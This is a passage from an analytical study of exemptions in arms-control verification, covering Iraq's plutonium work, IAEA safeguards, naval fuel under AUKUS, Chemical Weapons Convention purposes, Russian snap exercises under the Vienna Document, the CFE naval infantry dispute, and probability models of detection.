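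They soon used what they had learned on undeclared fuel. Between December 1988 and February 1989, Iraq made three fuel elements from undeclared natural uranium. It irradiated them in the IRT-5000, a safeguarded reactor that inspectors visited twice a year. The Iraqis apparently removed the elements at times so that inspectors would not see them. One element, irradiated for 22 days, yielded about half a gram of plutonium, and the other two, irradiated for 50 days, yielded about 2.2 grams. The chemists separated the plutonium between November 1989 and July 1990 in a building that safeguards inspectors had not been able to enter.

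Iraq had not yet processed two more elements when the war began. It put them in a steel cylinder full of water and loaded the cylinder on a truck, which it kept moving to avoid the first three inspection teams. The IAEA called this one of the most potentially dangerous deceptions its teams had encountered.

The two batches differ in legal status. Albright describes only the later separation, of 2.7 grams, as a violation of Iraq's safeguards agreement. Paragraph 37 does not forbid a state from reprocessing exempted fuel, and the exemption also removed inspectors' usual reason to ask where the assembly had gone.

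The plutonium reported adds up to about five grams, or about six according to a later inspection report, far too little for a weapon; a significant quantity is 8,000 grams. Albright found no evidence that Iraq was secretly building a larger separation plant. Iraq's main effort went into enriching uranium at undeclared sites. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also planned to seize 39.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel that was under full safeguards. The limit in paragraph 37 thus kept a bomb's worth of plutonium out of the exempt category, but it could not prevent a state from learning how to separate plutonium, since a few grams are enough for that.

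### What the IAEA changed

The immediate response was to clean up in Iraq. Inspectors poured cement into the glove boxes used for the plutonium work and cut the remote-handling arms off the shielded cells. According to an IAEA chronology, removing the plutonium was among the main tasks of the fifth inspection, in September 1991. At the time of the tenth, in February 1992, Iraq's latest declaration did not list plutonium, and officials explained that it had already gone to the agency's laboratory. In July 1991 the agency's board had called on Iraq to place all additional nuclear material under safeguards "regardless of quantity or location". The demand applied only to Iraq and still referred to the existing safeguards agreement, presumably including the article that allowed the exemption.

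The general change came in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states may choose to sign. It kept the paragraph 37 limits, but a state with a protocol in force must tell the agency how much material it has exempted under that paragraph, where the material is and what it is for. For recoverable material in non-nuclear uses, the state reports the quantities and uses only if the material is not yet in its final form and exceeds the paragraph 37 amounts. Inspectors may visit the declared locations to check for undeclared material or activity.

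In the United States, the *Draft Handbook for Sites*, written for firms and laboratories that the protocol affects, includes a separate form for holdings of exempted material. If Iraq had been under such a protocol in 1988, it would have had to report the location and use of its exempted assembly, or lie about them. Reporting does not stop reprocessing, but it gives the agency a specific statement to test. It also puts little burden on the state, which keeps its exemption and loses only the ability to use it unobserved. However, a state planning to cheat can decline the protocol.

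### Small quantities protocols

Many countries have too little nuclear material to exceed the paragraph 37 limits. From the early 1970s, the IAEA offered them a small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the safeguards agreement's operative provisions. A state qualified if it stayed under the limits and had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. It then did not have to give the agency an opening inventory, received no routine inspections, and did not have to supply the design of a new facility until six months before nuclear material arrived there.

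The protocol saved money for small states and for the agency, which did not want to send inspectors to look at a few hospital sources. But the agency could not check that a state qualified for the protocol, because the protocol suspended the reports and inspections that would have shown whether it did.

In September 2005 the board revised the standard text. A state with an existing or planned facility can no longer have the protocol. Other states must provide an initial report on their material and tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a facility, and the agency regains its right to inspect. Since the board could not rewrite agreements already in force, each state had to accept the new text. By September 2021, 69 states had amended protocols in force, according to *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, a review by the Japanese disarmament project Hiroshima for Peace. The agency's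 General Conference was still urging the rest to follow.

In 2021 Saudi Arabia was building a research reactor in Riyadh and planning nuclear power stations, but it still had the original protocol, so inspectors had no routine right to verify its stock. After years of pressure, it asked in 2024 to give up the protocol, and full safeguards procedures took effect at the end of that year. By then the exemption had outlasted its purpose by several years, and ending it still required the consent of the state that benefited from it.

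### Submarine fuel

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 contains the exclusion for naval reactor fuel, which is much larger than the exemptions in paragraphs 36 and 37. The NPT prohibits nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, and some governments negotiating the treaty wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. The paragraph therefore covers any military activity that the treaty does not forbid. Before withdrawing material, a state must tell the agency that the use does not conflict with any promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that the material will not go into explosives while outside safeguards.

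The state and the agency then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has a right to know the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. Its agreement covers only timing, reporting and similar procedures, and does not involve approving the military activity or learning classified information about it.

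Unlike paragraph 37, the provision sets no weight limit. A modern American or British attack submarine carries hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, many times the 25 kg of uranium-235 in a significant quantity. The wording also leaves unclear where the military activity begins. If it begins when the submarine's reactor starts up, only the sealed reactor is outside inspection. If it includes enriching the uranium or making the fuel, a state could withdraw much of its fuel cycle from inspection.

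No state had used paragraph 14 when Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Canada had considered using it in the 1980s for a submarine programme that it later cancelled. Under AUKUS, Australia is to buy American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s and later build a new class with Britain. It has been negotiating a paragraph 14 arrangement with the IAEA since 2023.

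Brazil has been developing its own submarine reactor for decades and opened talks with the agency in 2022. Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina and the two countries' joint inspection agency, expressly mentions submarines and provides for "special procedures" while the fuel is in use, whereas paragraph 14 refers to safeguards not applying. Brazil also enriches its own uranium and plans to stay below 20 per cent, while Australia will import finished reactors with weapon-grade fuel. Both countries were still negotiating at the end of 2025.

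James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in 2021 that the main danger was the precedent. He thought Australia was unlikely to build a bomb, but that another state could later cite its example to remove nuclear material from safeguards for a submarine that might never sail. Iran had already told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to develop naval propulsion, and South Korea obtained American support for nuclear-powered submarines in 2025. China objects more broadly, arguing that a nuclear-armed state may not transfer any weapon-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons, and that all IAEA members should settle the question together.

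The AUKUS governments reply that paragraph 14 has been part of the system since the 1970s and that the NPT does not prohibit naval propulsion. Australia will receive the fuel in welded reactor units that need no refuelling during the submarine's life. It has promised not to enrich uranium, make reactor fuel or reprocess spent fuel for the programme, and it has an Additional Protocol in force. To use the fuel in a weapon, it would have to open a unit and process highly radioactive material in plants it does not have. Brazil cites the explicit wording of its agreement and the procedures it has offered the agency. It has no Additional Protocol, so inspectors have weaker rights to look for undeclared work around its naval programme.

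Australia's answer is convincing for its own case, but it does not resolve Acton's objection, because a state that enriches its own uranium could cite the AUKUS case without adopting the sealed reactors or making the same promises. The wording of the first arrangement will therefore matter a good deal. If it limits the exemption to material inside the submarine and lets inspectors confirm what goes in and what comes out, states that later seek an exemption will find it harder to ask for more.

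### Permitted purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under nuclear safeguards, a state must account for its nuclear material and may then ask for an exemption. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, instead makes purpose part of the definition of a chemical weapon. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a purpose the convention does not prohibit and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The drafters wanted the ban to cover poisons nobody had yet invented without outlawing chlorine for water treatment.

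The purposes permitted under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention are peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on poisoning people, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. The quantity a state holds is evidence of its intent, because testing gas masks can explain a few grams of nerve agent but not several tonnes.

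For the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin and other nerve agents, the convention adds fixed limits. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for any of these purposes except protection need not be declared and faces no routine inspection. For mass-produced chemicals with a history as weapons, such as phosgene, a state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and plants that make more than 200 tonnes are subject to routine inspection.

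The drafters chose these figures with armies in mind. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents when it joined, so a tonne is militarily minor, but much smaller amounts are enough for terrorism or murder. A few kilograms of impure sarin killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and the 2018 attack in Salisbury on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal took far less than 100 grams of nerve agent. The convention's inspectors can examine a laboratory working on that scale only through a challenge inspection.

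### Law enforcement and drugs that act on the brain

The law-enforcement exemption has caused the most trouble. Police forces use tear gas, which the convention classes as a riot control agent, a category defined by rapid, short-lived effects. States may not use these agents as a method of warfare. They must declare which ones they hold, but not the quantities or locations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's phrase "law enforcement including domestic riot control" left open whether police could use chemicals stronger than riot control agents. In October 2002, armed Chechens took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol to put everyone to sleep before storming the building, and over 120 hostages died, nearly all from its effects. British government scientists later found traces of two drugs related to the painkiller fentanyl on survivors' clothing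 and in a urine sample. Russia treated the operation as law enforcement, and it had no duty to declare the drugs because they were neither on the convention's lists nor riot control agents.

Governments that wanted to close this gap worried that such drugs could kill, because a dose that sedates one person can be fatal to another and nobody can control how much of an aerosol each person breathes in. They also worried that the exemption could hide a military programme, because a state could develop, produce and practise spreading the drugs while describing all of it as police work.

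On 1 December 2021 the convention's members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia voted against. Opponents argued that the majority was in effect amending the convention without following the amendment procedure, and that the chemicals concerned had no agreed definition. Supporters replied that they were interpreting the existing text. The decision does not cover tear gas or drugs that police or doctors inject, and it does not require states to declare anything new. A state may still hold fentanyl-type drugs for hospitals, but it can no longer cite policing as a reason to load them into a spraying device.

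In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denied. That November the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention's inspections, reported that samples Ukraine had collected from a trench near the front contained CS, a common tear gas, but did not say who had used it. Both countries are allowed to own CS for their police, and because neither has to declare its stocks, inspectors had no inventory to check for missing grenades.

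## Military activities and platforms that need not be notified

Rules on military activities rely on notification because an exercise ends within days, and a ship or aircraft may be far away by the time anyone asks about it. Inspectors, by contrast, can count nuclear material or toxic chemicals months after a state has declared them. If an activity is exempt from notification, satellites may still photograph it, but other governments have to guess its purpose.

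Europe has the most detailed rules of this kind. According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), they began with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which called for early notice of exercises involving 25,000 or more personnel and made foreign observation optional. The 57 OSCE states, including Russia and the United States, now have a fuller set of politically but not legally binding commitments called the Vienna Document. They adopted it in 1990 and last revised it substantially in 2011. Anthony's SIPRI yearbook chapter, *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe*, describes one of the document's main aims as reducing the risk that a government mistakes another's training for the start of an attack.

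### What the Vienna Document covers

The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) sets two thresholds for military exercises, which the 2011 edition kept. At the lower threshold, a state must notify all the others at least 42 days before the exercise starts. At the higher one, it must also invite them to send observers. An exercise meets a threshold if it reaches any one of its troop or equipment figures.

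| Forces taking part | 42 days' notice | Foreign observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm or more | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious landing, helicopter landing or parachute assault | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The rules for land exercises count only forces that train in a single activity under a single operational command, and they require notice only if those forces form a division or at least two brigades or regiments. Two exercises of 8,000 troops under separate commands therefore need no notice, even if they are held side by side on the same day. The thresholds apply to the number present at any one time, so a state can also rotate a much larger force through the training area without notice. The same thresholds apply when a state moves and concentrates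 troops without holding an exercise.

Many more activities are exempt because of where they take place. The zone covers Europe as far east as the Ural Mountains and the former Soviet republics of Central Asia, so Russia can exercise in Siberia or on the Pacific coast without giving notice. Activity at sea and in the air counts only if it affects European security and is part of a notifiable activity on land. The host state must mention air forces in its notification of a land exercise if it expects 200 or more aircraft sorties, but a state need not give notice of a fleet or an air force training on its own, however large the exercise. Amphibious landings are the main exception.

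Ships and airlines do receive safety warnings about live firing, called Notices to Mariners and Notices to Airmen. These notices mark an area to avoid, but states do not have to explain what the forces inside it are preparing for. Lehti (2023), in *Use and abuse of international law*, a paper from a European centre that studies hybrid threats, reports that all four Russian fleets exercised in January and February 2022, just before the invasion of Ukraine. The warnings for these exercises closed large areas of sea from the Baltic to the Pacific.

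The most consequential exemption, in paragraph 41, waives the 42 days' notice for exercises called without advance notice to the troops, usually known as snap exercises. A commander who wants to test how fast troops can react cannot warn them six weeks ahead. If a snap exercise exceeds the notification level, the state must still notify the other states, but only once the troops start moving. Under paragraph 58, it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

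A separate chapter allows each state only one notifiable activity of more than 40,000 troops in three years and requires the state to announce it more than a year ahead. A snap exercise could not meet that requirement. However, the cap applies to activities "subject to prior notification", so a state could argue that it does not cover snap exercises at all.

### The snap exercise of February 2014

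Russia began to hold large snap exercises in early 2013. The one that February was the biggest of its kind in two decades, and Anthony counts six that year. Russian officials said that they were testing the results of military reform, which was a plausible reason. Aleksandr Golts, a Russian military analyst, explains in *Rehearsals for war*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, that about 80 per cent of army units had once been skeleton units that needed months to fill with reservists. The reforms of 2008 to 2012 abolished these and left a smaller number of units that could move within hours.

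On 26 February 2014, days after Ukraine's president fled Kyiv, President Putin ordered a snap inspection of the Western and Central military districts, the airborne troops and parts of the air force. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said it involved 150,000 soldiers. His deputy, Anatoly Antonov, said the Vienna Document applied to only 38,000 of them, for 72 hours. Most of the others were supposedly east of the Urals.

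Both of Antonov's figures were just within limits set by the document. An exercise of 38,000 troops was under the cap of 40,000, and by ending after 72 hours it stopped just before Russia would have had to invite observers. On 3 March, when the three days were over, Russia declared the inspection finished but left troops near the Ukrainian border. It described them as units training separately, each too small to reach the limits. By that description, they were exempt from the rule on joint exercises. It was less clear that they were exempt from the rule on concentrations of troops, which applies whether or not the units train together.

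Russian forces seized Crimea during the same days. Shoigu denied that the inspection was connected to events in Ukraine. The Moscow newspaper Vedomosti used photographs, videos and Ukrainian press reports to identify several airborne, tank and motorised units that had moved to regions near Ukraine. Golts concludes that the inspection was preparation for the operations in Crimea and later in eastern Ukraine. Anthony is more cautious, but writes that it appears to have put forces in position for Crimea and provided a smokescreen for the special forces and airborne troops who went in.

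Shoigu had announced the exercise himself, so the exemption did not keep it secret, but it gave Russia a lawful explanation for moving an army at short notice and kept foreign officers away for the three days that mattered most. The ordinary rule would have required notice in mid-January, before the crisis over Crimea had begun. A government planning to seize territory was unlikely to give honest notice, but without paragraph 41 the movement would clearly have breached the document from the start.

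Under the Vienna Document, a state that is worried about unusual military activity can demand an explanation within 48 hours and then a meeting within another 48. In 2014, governments sent such requests to both Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine also invited foreign military representatives to visit in early March, but unidentified armed men stopped them each time they tried to enter Crimea. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019, PIR Center, Moscow) cites an OSCE count of 19 verification activities in Ukraine and five in Russia by the end of October. Inspectors could therefore visit some places where forces were gathering, but not the territory Russia had taken.

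### Zapad 2017 and the observation threshold

Russia also holds a large planned exercise each autumn, which rotates among its military districts. Zapad ("west") is the one nearest to NATO, and Belarus takes part. For the exercise of 14 to 20 September 2017, Belarus declared a combined 12,700 Russian and Belarusian troops, which was enough to require notice but 300 below the threshold for requiring observers.

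In *Beyond Zapad 2017*, Litzenberger (2017) describes NATO's complaint about how Russia declares its exercises. He had just finished three years as the deputy American representative to the alliance, and NATO officials had told him that every exercise Russia had declared since 1991 was below 13,000 troops. In his account, Russia kept the numbers down by declaring short dates, holding nearby exercises under separate commands and calling snap exercises alongside planned ones. Signs along Belarus's western border warned residents to keep away between early August and the end of September, although the declared exercise lasted a week. Russia invited foreign attachés to watch for a day, but the Vienna Document requires an observation programme for as long as troop numbers exceed the threshold, with daily briefings and access to units. Litzenberger contrasts this with Saber Guardian 2017, an American-led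 exercise of about 25,000 troops that observers attended under the rules.

| Exercise | Figure given for the Vienna Document | Larger figure | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2013 | Below 13,000 | Up to three times the notified number, by outside estimates | Lehti |
| Snap inspection, February 2014 | 38,000 for 72 hours | 150,000, from Shoigu | ECFR |
| Vostok 2014 | None above 13,000 | Over 100,000, from Russian officials | Litzenberger |
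| Tsentr 2015 | None above 13,000 | 95,000 to 100,000, from Russian media | Litzenberger |
| Kavkaz 2016 | 12,500 at any one time in the south | Over 120,000, including civilians, from Russian media | Litzenberger |
| Zapad 2017 | 12,700 | Up to 100,000, expected by analysts beforehand | Litzenberger |
| Tsentr 2019 | Just below the threshold in the west | 128,000 elsewhere, from Russian officials | Lehti |

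Not all of the larger figures prove that a declaration was false. Vostok 2014 took place in the Far East, outside the zone. The Kavkaz figures are compatible with each other if troops rotated through the southern area, which the rules permit. Russian totals may also be propaganda. In July 2013 the defence ministry announced a snap inspection of 160,000 soldiers in the Eastern Military District, where it had no duty to declare them, and later said that they had 5,000 tanks and armoured vehicles. Golts points out that the district owned little more than 1,000, and that Russia could not have brought in 4,000 more by rail in two or three days. Lehti sees a double standard, in which Russia publishes large numbers where it has no duty to admit observers and small ones where it does.

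The case against Zapad is stronger because the exercise took place inside the zone and in one region. According to Lehti, a NATO assessment found that Russia had under-reported the number of troops in 2017, as it had in 2013. But Litzenberger thinks that fewer than 100,000 took part in 2017 and that outsiders may never learn the exact number. The dispute depends largely on whether the exercises north and south of Belarus were under the same operational command, and Russia's general staff is best placed to know.

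Russia replied that it had followed the rules. As Shakirov explains, paragraph 41 plainly allows snap exercises, and an exercise of 12,700 troops does not require observers. Western diplomats answered that so many unannounced exercises contradicted the spirit of the document, if not its letter. At an OSCE meeting in November 2016 they sought a new edition that would reveal more about Russian activity, but Russia did not consent. It argued that a new text could not repair European security while NATO pursued a policy of deterring Russia, and would wrongly suggest that cooperation was continuing as normal. Russia also had complaints about what the document leaves out. In the late 1990s it had proposed measures for navies, where NATO is strong, and Shakirov recommends that it propose them again, along with inspections of American missile-defence bases in Europe.

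Shakirov also recommends that Russia conduct its snap exercises more openly and hold one exercise above the threshold with full observation. Russia could have done both without changing the document. Its refusal weakens the claim that the shortage of observers resulted only from how the rules were written, though it does not prove that Russia misreported Zapad.

### From the invasion of Ukraine to 2026

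In early 2022 Russia again described a build-up as an exercise. Russia and Belarus both said that the Russian troops in Belarus were training and that their numbers complied with the Vienna Document. Ukraine called a meeting under the procedure for unusual military activities, but Russia did not attend. At the meeting, on 18 February, the United States estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. The estimate included internal security units and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine, so it is not directly comparable with the number exercising in Belarus, but it was more than ten times the level that requires observers. Russia invaded six days later, partly through Belarus.

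By then the exercise label deceived few Western governments about the size of the force, because American intelligence had tracked it and the US government had published much of this intelligence. The label still let Russia deny its intentions and gave other governments a reason to wait. Lehti argues that they should have imposed sanctions before the attack.

Belarus went beyond its obligations when it gave notice of a snap exercise that began on 3 February 2025. Mechanised units and reservists moved to designated areas and practised with drones and electronic warfare. The state news agency BelTA reported in *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness* (2025) that the defence ministry had voluntarily told the other states the exercise's aims, timing and number of participants. The word "voluntarily" implies that the exercise was below the notification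 level, since a larger snap exercise requires notice as soon as it starts.

In 2026 the Vienna Document formally remains in force, with its thresholds, inspection rights and network for exchanging messages. Its members have not agreed on a new edition since 2011, and Lehti judges that Russia has long failed to meet its reporting duties. The OSCE, the organisation behind the document, has also been short of money and support. At its ministerial meeting in December 2025, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Ministerial Council in Vienna*, the United States threatened to reconsider its participation, while Russia blamed the West for the loss of other arms control agreements. Reuters' *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years* (2026) reports that members agreed on a budget in March, with heavy cuts that Washington had demanded. States can still announce their exercises, as Belarus did, but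 they have little means of obliging others to do so.

### The naval infantry dispute of 1990 and 1991

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed on 19 November 1990, limited equipment, not activities. Each alliance could keep 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Some exemptions depended on who held a weapon, so a government could try to change the count by reassigning a unit.

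Article III told each state to count all such equipment in the area except for:

- items still in manufacture, or used only for research and development;
- items in historical collections;
- decommissioned items awaiting disposal;
- items awaiting export, or under refurbishment for it;
- armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters held by internal security forces;
- items passing through the area within a short fixed period.

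Navies were excluded from the negotiations at American insistence, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Before the treaty took effect, Moscow transferred three motorised rifle divisions from the army to the navy, as naval infantry and coastal defence units, and claimed that their weapons no longer counted. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an official American commentary, gives a total of more than 6,000 items of Soviet equipment left out of the count. That total also covers other organisations, such as the Strategic Rocket Forces, civil defence and DOSAAF, a society that gave civilians military training.

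The transfer affected inspections too. The number of inspections a CFE state had to accept depended on how many units and sites it declared, and in the treaty's first 120 days it was 20 per cent of that total. *Inspections and Verification*, an account of the treaty's rules, notes that land-based naval and coastal defence forces were not counted in this calculation, and that a state could refuse an inspection of them. For every five regiments Moscow moved to the navy, the other side would have lost one inspection in that period, along with the right to insist on inspecting those regiments. An agreement on AI computing that exempted military data centres would give states a similar incentive to reassign clusters to their armed forces.

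American officials disagreed about the Soviet motive. Some at the Pentagon thought generals who disliked the treaty were simply cheating. Others thought the Soviet general staff was protesting the exclusion of navies, which it had wanted the talks to cover. The Soviet legal argument was weak because Article III listed its exceptions, and naval ownership of a tank on land was not among them. The Congressional Budget Office recorded that no other party supported the Soviet interpretation.

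Washington held the CFE Treaty back from the Senate. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. 'Half a Loaf' on European Arms Treaty* reports that Moscow then offered to count half of about 5,000 disputed weapons. In May 1991 President Gorbachev sent the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with orders not to come home without a solution. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* recounts that the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, had told Moiseyev he would give up the units only over his dead body.

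The settlement allowed both sides to avoid formally abandoning their positions. In its *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), issued on 14 June, the Soviet government accepted obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty". It could keep up to 813 tanks, 972 armoured combat vehicles and 846 artillery pieces in coastal defence, and up to 120, 753 and 234 in naval infantry. It promised to offset these 3,738 items with cuts in its other forces. The Strategic Rocket Forces could have 1,701 armoured vehicles to guard their missiles. The navy thus kept its divisions, but the Soviet Union gained no extra weapons from the transfer.

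The negotiators could reach this result because Moscow had disclosed the equipment in dispute, so they knew roughly how many tanks were involved and could divide the number. No comparable bargain was possible over Zapad 2017 because the number itself was disputed. The CFE Treaty lasted until November 2023, when Russia completed its withdrawal and the NATO members suspended their participation in response.

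### Missile tests in India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan signed an agreement on 3 October 2005 that requires each to notify the other before testing a surface-to-surface ballistic missile launched from land or sea. Each must give notice at least three days before the start of the five-day period in which it plans to test. The launch site must be at least 40 kilometres from the border or the Line of Control in Kashmir, and the planned impact point must be at least 75 kilometres from either line.

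The agreement exempts cruise missile tests. Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile, the Babur, that August without telling India, and both countries have since deployed them. Radar can follow a ballistic missile from a distance because it climbs high, but a cruise missile flies low and can turn in flight, so the country it approaches may have little time to work out where it is going. Some cruise missiles can also carry nuclear warheads, so a neighbour could easily misread an unannounced test.

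In March 2022, India fired a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake, and it came down more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. It had no warhead and killed nobody, but India did not publicly explain the launch for two days. An obligation to announce tests three days ahead would not have prevented the accident, since nobody had planned the launch. A direct call within minutes would have been more useful, because there might be little time to respond to such an accident.

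### Concealment, false alarms and lost trust

A state may hide a violation behind an exercise, ship or aircraft that it does not have to announce, as Russia apparently did when it prepared to seize Crimea under cover of a snap inspection. A duty to notify does little against such a state, which can send a false notice as easily as none. Foreign officers have to be able to compare the notice with the forces on the ground, and the Vienna Document delays that comparison by exempting snap exercises from observation unless they last more than 72 hours.

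Military activity can cause a false alarm without violating any rule. In March 2014 a Russian military aircraft came within 100 metres of an airliner over the Baltic Sea with its transponder, which identifies it to air traffic control, switched off. Without a transponder signal, an aircraft may be invisible to civilian radar. That December, Swedish controllers had to turn another airliner away from an unidentified aircraft, which also proved to be Russian. Russia said it had broken no rule. Anthony notes that military aircraft may fly freely in international airspace, although international guidelines ask them to file a flight plan, keep the transponder on and stay in radio contact. Notification works well against this danger because a crew or government with no hostile plan usually benefits from being understood.

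Repeated use of an exemption can also erode trust, even if every use is legal and harmless. Many analysts feared that Russia would use Zapad 2017 to launch an attack or leave troops behind in Belarus, largely because of how it had used earlier exercises, but neither happened. Litzenberger suggests that Moscow may have welcomed the anxiety, since an unpredictable opponent is more intimidating. If so, better notification rules would not have restored confidence, because following them would have required Russia to give up something it valued.

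In a February 2025 message, Belarus told its neighbours why reservists were moving, which mainly helped prevent false alarms. Belarus could have built more trust by also inviting a few officers from those countries to observe.

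## How an exemption changes confidence in compliance

A common argument against exemptions is that a verification regime is only as strong as its least watched part. If a state can cheat where nobody looks, careful inspection everywhere else achieves little. The argument depends on four premises:

1. A cheater can move the forbidden activity into the exempt part.
2. The cheater knows where monitors cannot look.
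3. No other evidence reaches the exempt part.
4. Enough fits there to matter.

When all four are true, the conclusion follows. Often at least one of them is false, or only partly true.

Moving a forbidden activity can be expensive. Woolf points out that a state may have to build or alter facilities to hide a violation, and may end up less confident in the military value of what it has hidden. This objection is strong where forces have to train and test their weapons, but weaker where the exempt part already does similar work, since the cheater needs little new construction and has a lawful reason to keep visitors out. Moscow, for example, moved three divisions out of the CFE count largely by reassigning them to the navy.

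A treaty tells a potential cheater where inspectors may not go, but not what satellites, intercepts or informants might detect there. SIPRI quotes Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator of SALT II, who suspected that American monitoring was better than Moscow believed and that Soviet officials would worry more about cheating if they knew a little more about it. If Warnke was right, a cheater can easily misjudge which places are safe from detection.

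Evidence from outside an exempt site may also reveal activity inside it, because staff, supplies and finished products have to cross its boundary. Under START I, each side counted the other's missiles when they entered the force, monitored them in service and watched their elimination, so a missile from a secret plant would have had no earlier record if it appeared at a declared base. Woolf reports that by 2010 American analysts worried less about missiles that Moscow might have hidden before START, because these would have been ageing and probably poorly maintained. An activity that needs little from outside leaves less such evidence.

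Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, gave the best-known reply to the claim that an exemption can hide enough cheating to matter. He told the Senate that Soviet cheaters faced a "double bind", because cheating small enough to escape notice would be too small to matter militarily, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time for a response. That was reasonable for long-range missiles, when each side already had thousands of warheads, but it does not apply to biological weapons. These involve such small quantities that prohibited work can basically take place in a closet, according to GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a study by an international group of experts.

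### How likely monitors are to find a violation

Suppose a treaty covers 100 sites, a state is violating it at one of them, and inspectors visit 20 randomly chosen sites a year. If they always recognise a violation when they see one, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it in any year.

Suppose the treaty exempts ten of the sites. Inspectors then spread the same 20 visits over the other 90, so each of those sites' chance of a visit rises slightly, to 22 per cent. The overall chance of detection would still be 20 per cent if the state chose its site at random. But a state that intends to cheat will choose an exempt site, where inspectors will find nothing however many years inspections continue.

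Intelligence can make up much of this loss. If it has a 30 per cent chance of finding the exempt site each year, it has about an 83 per cent chance of finding it within five years (1 − 0.7⁵). Over the same period, random inspections would have about a 72 per cent chance of detecting a violation at one of the 90 open sites.

The 83 per cent figure assumes that the chance of detection each year is independent of what happened in earlier years. In practice, an agency may miss a site every year for the same reason, perhaps because the work is underground or nobody there will talk. In the extreme case, 30 per cent is the chance that intelligence can detect the site at all, and the chance of detection after five years is still 30 per cent. Governments that rely on intelligence to cover an exemption therefore need several sources that would not all fail for the same reason.

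Confidence also depends on how many sites are exempt. If a violation needs 12 sites and only ten are exempt, the state has to use at least two of the 90 open sites. Inspectors making 20 random visits in the first year would have about a 40 per cent chance of reaching at least one of those two.

### What a clean report is worth

A report that monitors found nothing is reassuring only if they would probably have found a violation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how reassuring. If *v* is the suspicion that a state is cheating before the report, and *p* is the chance that monitors would detect cheating, the suspicion that remains after a clean report is

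*v*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *vp*)

as long as monitors never raise false alarms. With a prior suspicion of 20 per cent and a detection probability of 90 per cent, this gives 0.02/0.82, or about 2 per cent.

| Suspicion before the report | After a clean report, detection probability 90% | Detection probability 30% | Detection probability zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 20% | 2% | 15% | 20% |
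| 60% | 13% | 51% | 60% |

If inspectors have no chance of detecting a violation, a clean report is no reason to be more confident in compliance. Governments can easily overlook this, because the report looks the same whether the inspectors searched everywhere or could not enter the places that mattered.

An exemption between friendly states does little damage to confidence in compliance, because suspicion was low to begin with. Paula DeSutter, who headed the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009 and criticised New START, wrote in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010) that an agreement with Britain would cause less concern than one with North Korea, Iran or Russia. Suspicion can change faster than treaties do. In 2002 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told the Senate that a new treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification because neither side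 had an interest in evading it, but few American officials would have said so by 2014.

An exemption also limits how far suspicion can fall. Suppose that half of the 20 per cent suspicion concerns cheating at open sites and half at exempt ones. Perfect inspection of the open sites that found no cheating would remove the first half and leave a suspicion of 0.1/0.9, or about 11 per cent. After that, only evidence from the exempt sites could lower suspicion further, however many inspectors were added at the open ones.

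### Inspection games

These calculations hold the inspection plan fixed and let only the cheater choose, whereas in an inspection game both sides choose. The inspector has limited resources and wants to deter violations or find them early, while the inspected state may gain by cheating and wants to avoid being caught. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces the models to work in the 1960s on inspecting a nuclear test ban. After 1968 analysts applied them to the accounting of nuclear material, and from 1985 they applied them to the INF and CFE treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

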